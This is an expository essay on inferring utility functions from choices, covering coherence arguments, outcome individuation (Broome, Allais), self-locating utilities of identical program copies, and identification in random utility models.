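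This function is the reward that the greedy planner needed to explain Ned's drinks, extended to every history. It fits a randomly twitching robot as well as it fits Ruth. It is useless for forecasting, because the observer has to know what the agent does after a given history before writing down the utility for it. By contrast, an observer who has inferred a strict ranking of ten fruits from pairwise choices can predict the choice from any larger bowl. With U, the observer would have to watch the agent choose from every such bowl, and still couldn't predict its choice on a second visit to the same bowl, because the history would be different by then.

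The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the construction against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that strong optimisation should remove incoherent behaviour from an agent because it wastes resources. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah and uses an example of Yudkowsky's to compare two domains for the utility function. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends on the state of the world at each moment, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started, when they could have stayed put. If utility depends on the whole course of events, they may like travelling in a circle.

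No theorem about coherent preferences determines which domain a utility function should have. Restricting utility to momentary states makes the circular trip a mistake, but it also excludes some ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book each year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment when the world contains enough evidence to show whether she has succeeded, because records can vanish or be false. A pianist who wants to play a whole song would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

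Even with the restriction to states, it is possible that no one ever counts as incoherent. The traveller comes home older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of Berkeley, so strictly speaking they never return to the state they left. An observer has to ignore these differences to call the trip a circle. The essay concludes that coherence exists only relative to the features people consider important, and proposes dropping it as a predictor of behaviour. That goes too far if an observer can find features that do support forecasts. Knowing where an agent came from may also help, because natural selection, or a training process that grades a program on its results, would tend to eliminate agents that waste a lot of resources on circular journeys. A taste for such journeys is therefore less likely in agents shaped by these processes than the proof alone suggests.

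### Deciding which differences matter

Dora buys oranges and grapes at a market. She swaps four of her oranges for a bag of grapes, and a few minutes later she swaps a bag of grapes for four oranges. An onlooker warns her that a dishonest trader could exploit such unstable preferences until she had no money left. She answers that she wants fruit that will keep for more than a week and gave away only fruit that would spoil sooner. She has as many oranges and grapes as before, and all of them will last.

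The onlooker couldn't tell from the swaps whether Dora was rational, because he didn't know what her utility function assigns numbers to. He thought it was kinds of fruit, when it was kinds of fruit and how long they would keep. Unlike the function U, Dora's explanation rules out some swaps. If she later swaps a fresh orange for grapes that are about to rot, he will have evidence against it. But she could then say that the grapes were sweeter, and after that cite their colour, so the onlooker needs some principle for deciding when to stop accepting new distinctions between outcomes.

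The philosopher John Broome proposed one in 1991. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home. His preferences form a circle like Ines's. The circle disappears if staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it count as different outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

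Broome allows the split only if the two outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is arguably such a difference, but having a cherry as the alternative is not. Ines must therefore be indifferent between her two apples, and her preferences remain circular.

An observer who applies this principle has to know what it is rational to care about, and no record of choices contains that information. In Filipović's variation on the example, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome, we have to know whether it is rational to rank the two versions differently, which is what the principle was supposed to tell us. Two observers who disagree about whether it does could watch Maurice make the same choices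 and disagree about whether he has a utility function or has made a mistake.

Broome accepts that his principle brings in values from outside. He uses the principle to argue against the view, inspired by David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent with one another. Consistency rules out nothing if people may split outcomes as they please, and any limit on splitting implies that some preferences, such as one between Ines's two apples, are irrational in themselves.

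In 1996 James Dreier raised a different objection, that a good reason for someone's pattern of choices may exist without being that person's reason. Clara might take the smaller of two slices because she was distracted, and she isn't consistent just because a polite guest would have done the same. Dreier would ask her which differences matter to her. He would also ask Maurice whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. Maurice can never face that choice, because refusing the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly, but his ranking still commits him to saying yes. If he says no, his preferences are circular even after the split.

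Dreier's method therefore gives transitivity some content, but only for an observer who can ask the agent questions, as with Tess's imagined probabilities of a breakdown. Filipović objects that the method is still too lenient, because Ines could say that she would rather have an apple whose alternative was a banana than have a cherry, and she would then count as rational. Baccelli and Mongin add that such questions work better for choices about cake and tea than for complicated gambles, where people may not recognise the theorist's distinctions as their own.

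### Preferences over having a choice

Some differences between outcomes never show up in choices at all. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a person whose utility depends on both what she gets and what she could have had. The numbers here are one way of filling in their example:

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| Someone imposes a painful death on her | 3 |
| Someone gives her cake without asking | 2 |
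| She can have either and takes the cake | 1 |
| She can have either and takes death | 0 |

She takes the cake whenever she has the choice, even though she would be best off if someone killed her painfully without asking. Letting her choose between a future with only cake and one with only death doesn't reveal this, because both outcomes are still available while she chooses, so she again takes the cake. Köszegi and Rabin show that more elaborate sequences of choices fail for the same reason.

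They don't think anyone is like this. They argue that even the most ordinary judgement about welfare relies on an assumption that choices cannot test. If a woman picks blueberries over huckleberries, and we conclude that a host should serve her blueberries, we assume that she ranks the berries the same way whether or not she has to choose. They use this to defend their own assumptions about mistakes, since economists who reject such assumptions rely on others that cannot be checked either.

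Clara's case is a less far-fetched example of the problem. She never takes the largest slice, but she might be delighted if her host put it on her plate. The host cannot find out by asking whether she would like it, because saying yes would count as taking it.

### Restrictions that restore a test

The simplest remedy is to leave the choice set and the past out of the description of outcomes. Economists do this when they assign utilities to baskets of goods, and it allows the weak and strong axioms to rule out some patterns of choice. This works well for groceries, since few shoppers care which other baskets they could have bought, but at a tea party it leaves Clara without a utility function. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality only in some areas of life. The axioms would still rule out some choices in those areas, but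 someone has to specify which areas they are.

A less drastic remedy lets the choice set matter in one specified way. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a 2009 theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids certain options in each choice set, and the agent chooses from the rest. If the norm forbids the largest slice on offer, Clara takes the largest slice she is allowed. Her choices then fit a simple preference for more cake, with utilities of 3 for large, 2 for medium and 1 for small.

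Baccelli and Mongin note that when they adapt contraction consistency to this theory, Sen's two plates again satisfy it only trivially. A plate with a fourth, enormous slice would provide a real test. Suppose the enormous slice makes the large one permissible, and Clara takes the small one. She was also free to take the medium slice, which she chose over the small one from the plate of three. No ranking of sizes combined with this norm fits both choices.

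The theory requires the observer to know the norm. If any norm is allowed, the observer can posit one that forbids everything except what the agent takes, and then no choice could contradict the theory. Clara's choices also don't show that the norm is separate from her tastes. An observer who assigns the highest utility to the second-largest slice predicts the same choice from every plate. But that observer would serve her the second-largest slice, while one who thinks she is following the norm would serve her the largest.

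It is also possible to admit a new feature into the domain and require it to work in the same way everywhere. The economist Maurice Allais's paradox from 1953 shows how much this demands. An agent draws one of a hundred numbered balls and receives a prize in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
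| Second choice: safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: gamble | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. No utility function for money allows this, because the expected utility of the safer option exceeds that of the gamble by the same amount in both choices, 0.11u(100) − 0.10u(500) − 0.01u(0). The agent should therefore take the safer option both times or gamble both times.

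Some philosophers reply that winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome in the two choices. In the first, the agent would bitterly regret turning down a certain 100 million, whereas in the second the agent would probably have won nothing anyway. Baccelli and Mongin answer that anyone who appeals to regret must apply it to every outcome. Regret depends on how a prize compares with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On ball 11 that amount is 100 million in both choices, so the regret is the same. In standard theories of regret, the agent again makes the same decision both times.

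Disappointment works better, because it depends on what the same option might have paid on other balls. Suppose the agent values money at face value, but finds any prize below an option's average disappointing, which is as bad as losing 50 million. The first gamble pays 139 on average and disappoints 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth 139 − 45 = 94, less than the certain 100. In the second choice, the gamble is worth 50 − 45 = 5 and the safer option 11 − 44.5 = −33.5, so the agent makes the same two choices as Allais.

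This explanation gives up the *sure-thing principle*, which says that a prize the two options share, such as the one on balls 12–100, should make no difference to the choice between them. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that theories of regret and disappointment can preserve that principle for money or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility, let outcomes include more than money, and restrict the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin think this is impractical for regret, and Schwarz accepts that they may be right.

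The fixed cost of disappointment is a restriction of this sort, and an observer can test it. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a certain 75 million and an even chance of 200 million or nothing. The gamble pays 100 million on average and disappoints half the time, so each disappointment must cost 50 million. An even chance of 400 million or nothing should then be worth 200 − 25 = 175 million. If the agent prefers a certain 150 million to that second gamble, no fixed cost is consistent with both choices.

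## Can two agents with the same code have different utilities?

When Clara takes the last slice of cake, she can describe the outcome as "I have the cake", while Hugo can describe the same outcome as "someone else has the cake". This difference is easy to overlook with people, because Clara and Hugo differ in so many other ways. Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* that two copies of a computer program can have different goals even when every line of their code is identical.

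Skalse defines a utility function as a function from possible world states to numbers, and says that an agent optimises such a function if it pushes its environment towards states with higher values. Suppose someone puts two copies of a program whose goal is to gain resources in the same environment. Each copy pushes towards states in which it, rather than the other copy, has the resources, so by this definition they optimise different utility functions.

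### Two copies and ten coins

Suppose the copies run on identical machines at desks 1 and 2, with a box beside each desk. An experimenter asks each copy to divide ten coins between the boxes, putting either seven in box 1 and three in box 2 (7/3) or the reverse (3/7).

| Who chooses | Takes | Rejects | Coins for the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 7/3 | 3/7 | 7 rather than 3 |
| Copy 2 | 3/7 | 7/3 | 7 rather than 3 |

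An observer who knows the agents share the same code might pool these choices, as if one agent had made both. If the outcomes are world states, the pooled record violates the weak axiom, because it contains a choice of 7/3 over 3/7 and another of 3/7 over 7/3. If the outcomes are "coins for me", the choices are consistent, and any utility function that rises with the chooser's own coins fits both.

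The observer could also keep the two records separate, taking copy 1's utility to be the number of coins in box 1 and copy 2's to be the number in box 2. These are different functions of world states, as Skalse says, but they don't always conflict. If the experimenter offered a choice between five coins in each box and three in each, both copies would choose five, and an observer who saw only such offers would have no reason to suspect that the functions differed.

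### Whether the word "me" makes the difference

In the comments on Skalse's post, Robert Miles traces the difference to words such as "me" and "I". Both copies contain an instruction to maximise the resources that "I" control, but "I" refers to a different copy in each. Miles concludes that the part of the code we are tempted to call a utility function assigns numbers to world states only once somebody specifies which agent is running it.

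Another commenter, Vaniver, imagines clones called Alice and Bob who each want dollars in their own wallet. They fight over dollars because cloning does not make them point to the same wallet. Vaniver is willing to say that the clones have the same source code, but can't see how to produce such a conflict without pointers of this kind, and so doubts how far the argument extends.

Chris van Merwijk thinks the claim that agents with the same code can have different utility functions extends to almost all possible agents. On this view, two identical worms have different utility functions simply because their atoms are in different places. The commenter philh objects that, on Skalse's definitions, such agents would be optimising the same function by taking different actions.

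An observer can test whether philh or van Merwijk is right about a given pair of agents. Suppose one copy of a tree-planting robot works in Leeds and another in York, and each plants trees where it is. Both may want as many trees in the world as possible, in which case they have the same utility function, or each may want trees near itself. The observer can offer the robot in Leeds one new tree in Leeds or two in York. If it takes the two in York, its location has changed only its actions. If it takes the one in Leeds, its ranking of world states probably differs from its twin's. A real worm couldn't respond to an offer of food for a worm somewhere else, so watching worms can't settle the disagreement.

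The coin choices need the same check. A copy that cared only about the total number of coins would be indifferent between 7/3 and 3/7, so it might take either. If copy 1 takes 7/3 over 3/9, it isn't maximising the total, because 3/9 has two more coins.

Linda Linsefors gives an example she considers even simpler than Skalse's. If the copies are programs that learn to increase a reward signal, each will try to increase its own signal, and the two signals are physically distinct. Such a program doesn't need the word "me" anywhere in its code, because it only has to increase whatever number arrives at its input.

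### Utility for a world and a place in it

We can make Miles's point exact with a *self-locating* utility function u(w, i), which gives a number to being individual i in world w. In the coin example, u(w, i) is the number of coins in i's box, and both copies have this function. Setting i to 1 or 2 turns it into a function of w alone:

| | 7/3 | 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| u(w, 1) | 7 | 3 |
| u(w, 2) | 3 | 7 |

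The copies therefore have the same utility function over pairs of worlds and individuals, but different utility functions over worlds alone. If u did not depend on the individual i, as when both copies want the largest total, they would also have the same utility function over worlds.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that all beliefs and desires have this form. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one found out, he would learn something without ruling out any world he had thought possible. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and to want something is to want to have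 a property, such as being healthy.

Lewis thinks decision theory needs only a small change to allow for this. Instead of assigning probabilities and utilities to worlds, it should assign them to *centred worlds*, each of which is a world together with an individual in it. His example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out from books that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford and has to go down to get out, and the other is in the Widener library and has to go up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four possible worlds, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight cases. In the world where both men go down, only the man at Stanford escapes. Lingens can't say how good that world is for him because he doesn't know which man he is, but he can give a utility to each of the eight cases.

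Lewis took the Lingens example from John Perry, who preferred a different account. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

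Perry distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes in that state. All shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect them all to look in their own carts. But each believes something about a different person, because what they believe depends on who they are as well as on their state.

If we extend Perry's distinction to utilities, the copies are in the same state but want different states of the world. Lewis would say that they want the same thing, namely to have more coins, just as two people can both want to be healthy. He thinks this because, in his view, we describe beliefs and desires mainly to describe states of the head and what they cause. He discusses Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume and whose head may match Hume's in every relevant way. Lewis thinks the two men then believe the same thing, although Hume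 is right and Heimson is wrong.

Agents can also agree about worlds while differing in their self-locating desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), A wants to lead and B wants to follow, so both favour worlds in which A leads and B follows. Two identical agents who both wanted to lead would favour different worlds, since each would want to be the leader.

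### Copies that choose before they look

Suppose the program must choose between 7/3 and 3/9 before it finds out which desk it is at, and it thinks both desks are equally likely. It expects (7 + 3)/2 = 5 coins from 7/3 and (3 + 9)/2 = 6 from 3/9, so both copies choose 3/9. Once copy 1 sees that it is at desk 1, it would rather have 7/3.

In a comment on Skalse's post, cousin_it argues that very smart copies would never reach this disagreement. Before observing anything, they would rewrite themselves to maximise a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, with weights equal to the initial probability of being each copy. With equal weights, both copies would still choose 3/9 after looking. Unequal weights can disadvantage one copy. If the program were initially 90 per cent sure that it was copy 1, 7/3 would be worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 and 3/7 only 3.4, so copy 2 would give itself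 three coins when it could have had seven.

*Where do selfish values come from?* (Wei Dai, 2011) describes an egoist that is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would prefer that copy to choose the two units, but a copy that is still an egoist will take the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent before it is copied.

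Skalse replied to cousin_it that agents with different preferences always have a reason to cooperate if they would do better by cooperating than by fighting, so the argument would equally show that very intelligent agents of any kind seldom have different utilities. In response, cousin_it called copies a special case, because before any observation they reason identically and barely need to bargain. Van Merwijk pointed out that an agent may not know it has copies, or may be unable to reprogram itself without first observing something. Two human sociopaths, for example, could not adopt the average of their utility functions without significant changes to their brains. In reply, cousin_it said the argument was mostly about idealised agents.

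Even for idealised agents, the argument is about how long the difference would last, while Skalse claims only that it can exist. The copies gain from adopting a shared utility because their selfish utilities rank some worlds differently, and when they adopt it they stop running the original program. An observer also cannot assume that all copies will have adopted it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that when agents are unsure which of several individuals they are, the right decision depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

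### Swapping desks and crossing cables

An observer who knows that copy 1 takes 7/3 still doesn't know what it wants. It may want coins in box 1, coins in whichever box is beside its desk, or a high reading from its sensor. Suppose a scale under each box counts the coins and sends the number along a cable to the machine at the desk beside it. Two experiments together distinguish the three possibilities. In one, the experimenter swaps the machines, plugs each into the cable at its new desk and leaves the boxes in place. In the other, the machines stay at their original desks and the experimenter crosses the cables, so that machine 1 receives the count from box 2.

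| What copy 1 wants | At first | Machines swapped | Cables crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins in box 1 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| Coins in the box at its desk | 7/3 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| A high reading from its sensor | 7/3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The experimenter has to tell the copies about each change and make sure they understand it. Otherwise, a copy that wanted a high reading might take 7/3 after the cables were crossed because it still believed that its cable came from box 1.

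The possibility in the top row raises a question about what counts as the same code. The program itself can't contain the words "box 1", because copy 2 would then fill box 1 too, and it doesn't. But each copy might have read the number on its desk when it first started and stored it. The copies would then have the same source code but different memories, and someone who counts stored data as part of the program could deny that they were still copies.

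The result of a swap also depends on what the experimenter moves. A comment on Dai's essay compares an agent's idea of itself to a number that gives the location of some data in a computer's files. The same number leads to different data on another computer, but it still leads to the same data if somebody carries the whole computer to another room. Similarly, if the experimenter moved each machine together with its box and cable, copy 1 would take 7/3 regardless of what it wanted, so the swap would reveal nothing.

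*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) discusses a thermostat that is even easier to transplant. Its few internal states concern a room's temperature only because of what it is connected to, and with other connections it could regulate something else. A device with more varied connections to the world is harder to move without disrupting how it works, and an observer has fewer ways to interpret its states. If the copies had cameras and could spend their coins, for example, the experimenter could devise many more tests than the two in the table.

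### What no test can settle

Suppose copy 1 takes 3/7 after the machines change places. One observer says its utility function has changed from coins in box 1 to coins in box 2. Another says it has had the same self-locating function throughout and only its position has changed. The two observers will agree about every later choice, provided the copy knows where it is.

Watching a copy choose without knowing which desk it is at doesn't help observers decide between the two accounts, but it does tell them more about the scale. Suppose the observer who believes in two functions doubles all the numbers for desk 2. The predicted choices of a copy that knows its position stay the same. But a copy that thought the desks equally likely would now be predicted to value 7/3 at (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5 and 3/7 at (3 + 14)/2 = 8.5, when in fact it is indifferent between them. The observer therefore has to put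 both functions on a common scale. After that, the accounts contain the same information, because u(w, i) is a list with one function of worlds for each position. Lewis took a similar view of his disagreement with Perry. He showed how to translate his own account into Perry's and was sure that Perry's worked as well, but thought it needlessly complicated.

Dai describes a selfish agent that suits the first observer's way of speaking. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Both copies would begin by valuing all the coins equally, and copy 1 would stop caring about copy 2 when it saw the number on its desk. This agent makes the same choices between splits as one with the self-locating function if the copies initially think the desks equally likely, but not if they are 90 per cent sure of being at desk 1. In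 that case, before looking, the agent that cares about everyone still takes 3/9 over 7/3 because 12 coins are more than 10, while the self-locating agent takes 7/3 because it values that split at 6.6 and 3/9 at 3.6.

No experiment can settle a different question about identity. *Haecceitism* is the view that there could be a second world exactly like the world of Lewis's gods in every describable respect, except that each god has the other's place in it. Suppose that the two desks and machines were also exactly alike, without numbers. An agent might prefer the world in which copy 1 leads one of the two lives to the world in which copy 2 does. No experimenter could offer it that choice, because the two worlds would not differ in anything that anyone could do or observe. Moving a machine from one desk to another is different because someone can watch it happen.

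This affects whether Skalse's two functions exist. Without numbers or any other difference between the desks, 7/3 and 3/7 are the same describable state, in which one copy has seven coins and the other has three. A function of describable states must give them the same value. Schwarz attributes to Robert Stalnaker a rival to Lewis's account that avoids this problem. It includes facts about which individual is which in the description of the world, so "coins for copy 1" is an ordinary function of world states. On Stalnaker's account, a god who knew all such facts would also know which god he was. Lewis denies this, because a god could know which of the two worlds was his and still not know which mountain he was on.

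### Different code that behaves alike

Programs with different code can also behave alike. Suppose one program is written to fill box 1 and another to fill the box beside its desk. At desk 1 they would make the same choices, but at desk 2 they would choose differently.

Two agents can have the same self-locating utility without having the same code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ruth Millikan imagined creatures who have no word like "I". Each has a special name for itself, which it uses only in thoughts about itself as itself. John might use "JP" in this way and David "DL". Programmers could similarly write two coin-gathering programs that use different names, each linked to whichever machine is running the program. Even if the two programs were swapped between desks, each would gather coins for itself, just as the identical copies do.

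Other programs might differ much more and still make the same choice from every set of options in every position. Behaviourists and their critics disagreed, in the case of Priya and Viktor, about whether such programs could want different things.

### Whether the difference is real

One could argue that the copies' utilities differ only because of how outcomes are described, since nothing inside the copies differs. If they swap places, each does what the other did before. An observer who describes outcomes as "coins for me" finds one utility function and an observer who describes them as world states finds two, though neither is wrong about the copies.

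Some philosophers deny that there is anything special about self-location. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which defends Perry, quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's claim that "the entire topic is an illusion". Cappelen and Dever compare the messy shopper to someone who keeps passing Superman while looking for Clark Kent, without realising that they are the same man. Philosophers have long known that people can think of one individual in two ways and fail to connect them. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are, in the sense he intended.

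Ignorance of this sort can't explain the copies' choices, since each copy may know every name and description of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case of Perry's with the same structure, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers know whom the bear is attacking, but one curls into a ball and the other runs for help. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that no new theory of belief is necessary, an explanation of why the hikers act differently has to include something about their positions.

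The best evidence that the difference is real is that the copies can conflict. If each can take coins from the other's box, they will compete, and anyone who can help only one of them has to decide which. Copies that wanted the largest total would have no reason to compete. An engineer who knew only that two machines ran the same code could not tell whether they would compete. Rohin Shah asked under Skalse's post why he should care about the result, and this is one answer. Another is that an observer who pools the choices of many identical robots, and describes the outcomes as world states, may conclude that the robots are inconsistent even though they all follow the same simple rule.

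Those who call the difference in utilities an artefact are right that it doesn't lie in the code, and that the number of utility functions depends on the domain the observer picks. Skalse is also right that the copies rank the same states of the world differently, and their conflict over the coins is the same in any domain.

But two agents with the same code can differ in the function u(w, i) itself, as well as in the i that their positions supply. Suppose the program simply increases the number that arrives along its cable, and an engineer replaces the scale at desk 2 with one that counts pebbles. Copy 1 will go on collecting coins and copy 2 will start collecting pebbles, although their code hasn't changed. We could still say that both want a high reading. But if we describe what they want in terms of coins and pebbles, identical code gives them the same self-locating utility only when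 their connections to the world are also the same.

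## One noisy agent or a mixture of preferences?

An observer watching two copies of a program can record each copy's choices separately, but often an observer has only totals. Hotel staff may know that 85 per cent of guests take an apple when the breakfast bowl holds apples and bananas, but not who took what, or whether the same guest would choose differently the next day. Economists often explain such figures with the *random utility model*, which goes back to work by H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak around 1960. The model assigns a probability to each possible ranking of the options. Each choice begins with a random draw of one ranking, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked option available. The draw can represent a different guest coming to breakfast or a change in a single guest's mood.

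### Errors and changing tastes

One preference with some carelessness can produce the same figures. Suppose Ruth ranks apple above banana above cherry, but picks a fruit at random 30 per cent of the time. She takes the apple over the banana 70 + 15 = 85 per cent of the time, and from the full bowl of three 70 + 10 = 80 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that 75 per cent of a hotel's guests share Ruth's ranking, and 5 per cent hold each of the other five. Their totals match Ruth's for every bowl. This is because the mix is the same as 70 per cent with her ranking and 30 per cent spread evenly over all six, and that 30 per cent take each fruit equally often. But Ruth likes apples best every morning, while a fifth of the guests prefer another fruit.

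The softmax rule can also describe either one noisy agent or a mixture of preferences, because the randomly varying payoffs in the economists' version amount to a mixture of rankings. Some patterns of choice, however, can't come from any mixture. If apples became more popular when the hotel added cherries to the bowl, the observer could reject the random utility model, because in that model a new option can only draw choosers away from the old ones.

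Chambers, Echenique and Lambert pick the ranking that conflicts with the fewest choices, which assumes from the start that the agent has one preference and sometimes makes errors. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out a problem with reading choices this way. An agent who is indifferent between two fruits may sensibly toss a coin, but an index that counts departures from the best-fitting strict ranking scores that agent as the least rational possible.

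### Two hotels with the same totals

Block and Marschak showed that with three options, the choice frequencies from every choice set determine the share of each ranking. In 1998 Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options in which they don't. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present it with an apple (a), a banana (b), cherries (c) and a dragonfruit (d). Suppose half the guests at the Albion hotel rank the fruit abcd and half rank it badc. At the Bristol, half rank it abdc and half bacd. The table covers all eleven bowls with at least two kinds of fruit.

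| Fruit in the bowl | Albion: abcd | Albion: badc | Bristol: abdc | Bristol: bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, with or without c and d (4 bowls) | a | b | a | b |
| a but not b, with c, d or both (3 bowls) | a | a | a | a |
| b but not a, with c, d or both (3 bowls) | b | b | b | b |
| c and d only (1 bowl) | c | d | d | c |

In every row, the two Albion guests together take the same fruit as the two Bristol guests. An observer could therefore try every possible bowl, count the choices of a million guests at each hotel, and find no difference, even though no guest at one hotel ranks the fruit the same way as any guest at the other.

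The difference would matter if the hotels packed two kinds of lunch bag, one with an apple and cherries and the other with a banana and a dragonfruit. Every Albion guest could have a bag with their favourite from each pair, but no Bristol guest could.

### How the top of a ranking goes with the bottom

Half the guests at each hotel prefer apples to bananas, and half prefer cherries to dragonfruit. The guests who prefer apples are the same people who prefer cherries at the Albion, but different people at the Bristol. The totals taken from separate bowls are the same at both hotels, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

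Jean-Claude Falmagne's 1978 work lets us say exactly what the totals show. For each fruit and each set of other fruits, they determine the share of guests who rank precisely that set above it. To find the share who put apple and banana in the top two places and cherry third, the observer starts with the share who take cherries from a bowl of cherries and dragonfruit. From this the observer subtracts the share who still take cherries when an apple is added and the share who still take them when a banana is added instead, then adds back the share who take them from the full bowl. For both hotels this gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. The calculation does not show whether those guests put the apple or the banana first.

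*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) represents this as a flow through a network. Each ranking is a route from the full bowl to the empty one, removing the best remaining fruit at each step. At both hotels, half the flow removes the apple and then the banana, and half removes them in the opposite order. The two halves meet at the bowl of cherries and dragonfruit and then divide again. The observer can tell how much flow enters and leaves that bowl along each link, but not which incoming flow continues along which outgoing link.

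When two rankings have the same options in their top places, equal numbers of people who hold them can exchange the bottom parts of their rankings without affecting any total. This creates ambiguity only if the top and bottom parts each contain at least two options, so there is none with three options. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, prove that ambiguity has no other source. Two mixtures give the same totals from every choice set exactly when a series of such exchanges turns one into the other.

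In their example, voters rank high-speed rail (a), buses (b), congestion charges (c) and bike lanes (d). Straw polls fit a population with 25 per cent abcd, 25 per cent badc, 37.5 per cent abdc and 12.5 per cent bacd. A planner wants to know the size of the abdc group, who are suburban commuters. If all the abcd and badc voters swap the last two places of their rankings with each other, the abdc group grows to 62.5 per cent. If all the bacd voters instead swap with an equal number of abdc voters, it shrinks to 25 per cent. The polls are compatible with any figure from 25 to 62.5 per cent.

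Turansick proves that a mixture is the only one that fits the totals if no two of its rankings could make such an exchange and produce different rankings. This test requires no assumption about which rankings people hold, although the observer generally needs totals from every choice set. A mixture of half abcd and half abdc passes, because both rankings begin with ab. But any mixture that fits a softmax agent's choices among four or more options fails. If such an agent likes all four fruits equally, its choices fit a mixture in which all 24 rankings are equally common, but also one in which abcd and badc never occur. An observer can therefore never confirm that every ranking has some supporters.

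### Ordering the options

If the totals fail Turansick's test, the observer has to restrict the candidates. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, assume that the options have a known order, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and that people can be lined up to match it. Along the line from the most extravagant guest to the thriftiest, the preference between any two fruits switches at most once, from the more expensive to the cheaper. At most one mixture of this *single-crossing* kind fits any set of totals.

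An observer can test the assumption in two ways. If it holds, removing a fruit never makes another fruit less popular. It also implies that if anyone takes the middle one of three fruits, removing the fruit at one end of the order doesn't change the share of the fruit at the other end.

The totals from Fishburn's example pass both tests, but they don't show which order is correct. If apples are cheapest, followed by bananas, cherries and dragonfruit, thrifty guests prefer apples to bananas and cherries to dragonfruit, so the observer infers the Albion's mixture. If dragonfruit are cheaper than cherries, the observer infers the Bristol's mixture. Turansick uses this pair of orders to show that the assumption supplies the missing link between the top of each ranking and the bottom. The observer needs some reason to think that a single trait, such as thrift, drives both choices.

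Caradonna and Turansick extend the idea to totals that no single-crossing mixture fits. Given any order of the options, their rule picks exactly one mixture whenever at least one fits. When the four policies in their example are ordered from most to least expensive (a, b, d, c), the rule puts the suburban commuters at 62.5 per cent. Swapping congestion charges and bike lanes in the order changes that figure to 25 per cent. These are the two ends of the possible range, so a planner who used the rule without a good reason for the order would get a precise answer with no more support than before.

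### Limiting the list of rankings

The observer may instead have a list of the possible rankings. *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, by Chambers and Turansick, gives a condition on this list called *edge decomposability*. An edge is one step on a route through Turansick's network, such as taking the cherries once the apple and banana have gone. A list is edge decomposable if, in any group of rankings from it, at least one has a step that no other ranking in the group has. The observer can then work out the rankings' shares one at a time.

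Suppose the list is abcd, badc and abdc. If 20 per cent of guests take the banana from the full bowl, badc must have a 20 per cent share, since no other ranking on the list puts the banana first. If 50 per cent take cherries over dragonfruit, abcd must have a 50 per cent share. That leaves 30 per cent for abdc. If bacd is added, the list no longer meets the condition, because each step in the network then belongs to two of the four rankings.

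The observer can check the condition before collecting any data, but the totals may not show whether the list is complete. In the example, the same totals also fit a population with 30 per cent abcd, 50 per cent abdc, 20 per cent bacd and no one with badc.

Lists from single-crossing mixtures always satisfy the condition, and so do many other lists. One example is abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, the four-option version of the rankings that made the hiring committee's majority votes form a cycle. Each ranking has a different favourite, so its share is the fraction of choices from the full bowl that go to its favourite.

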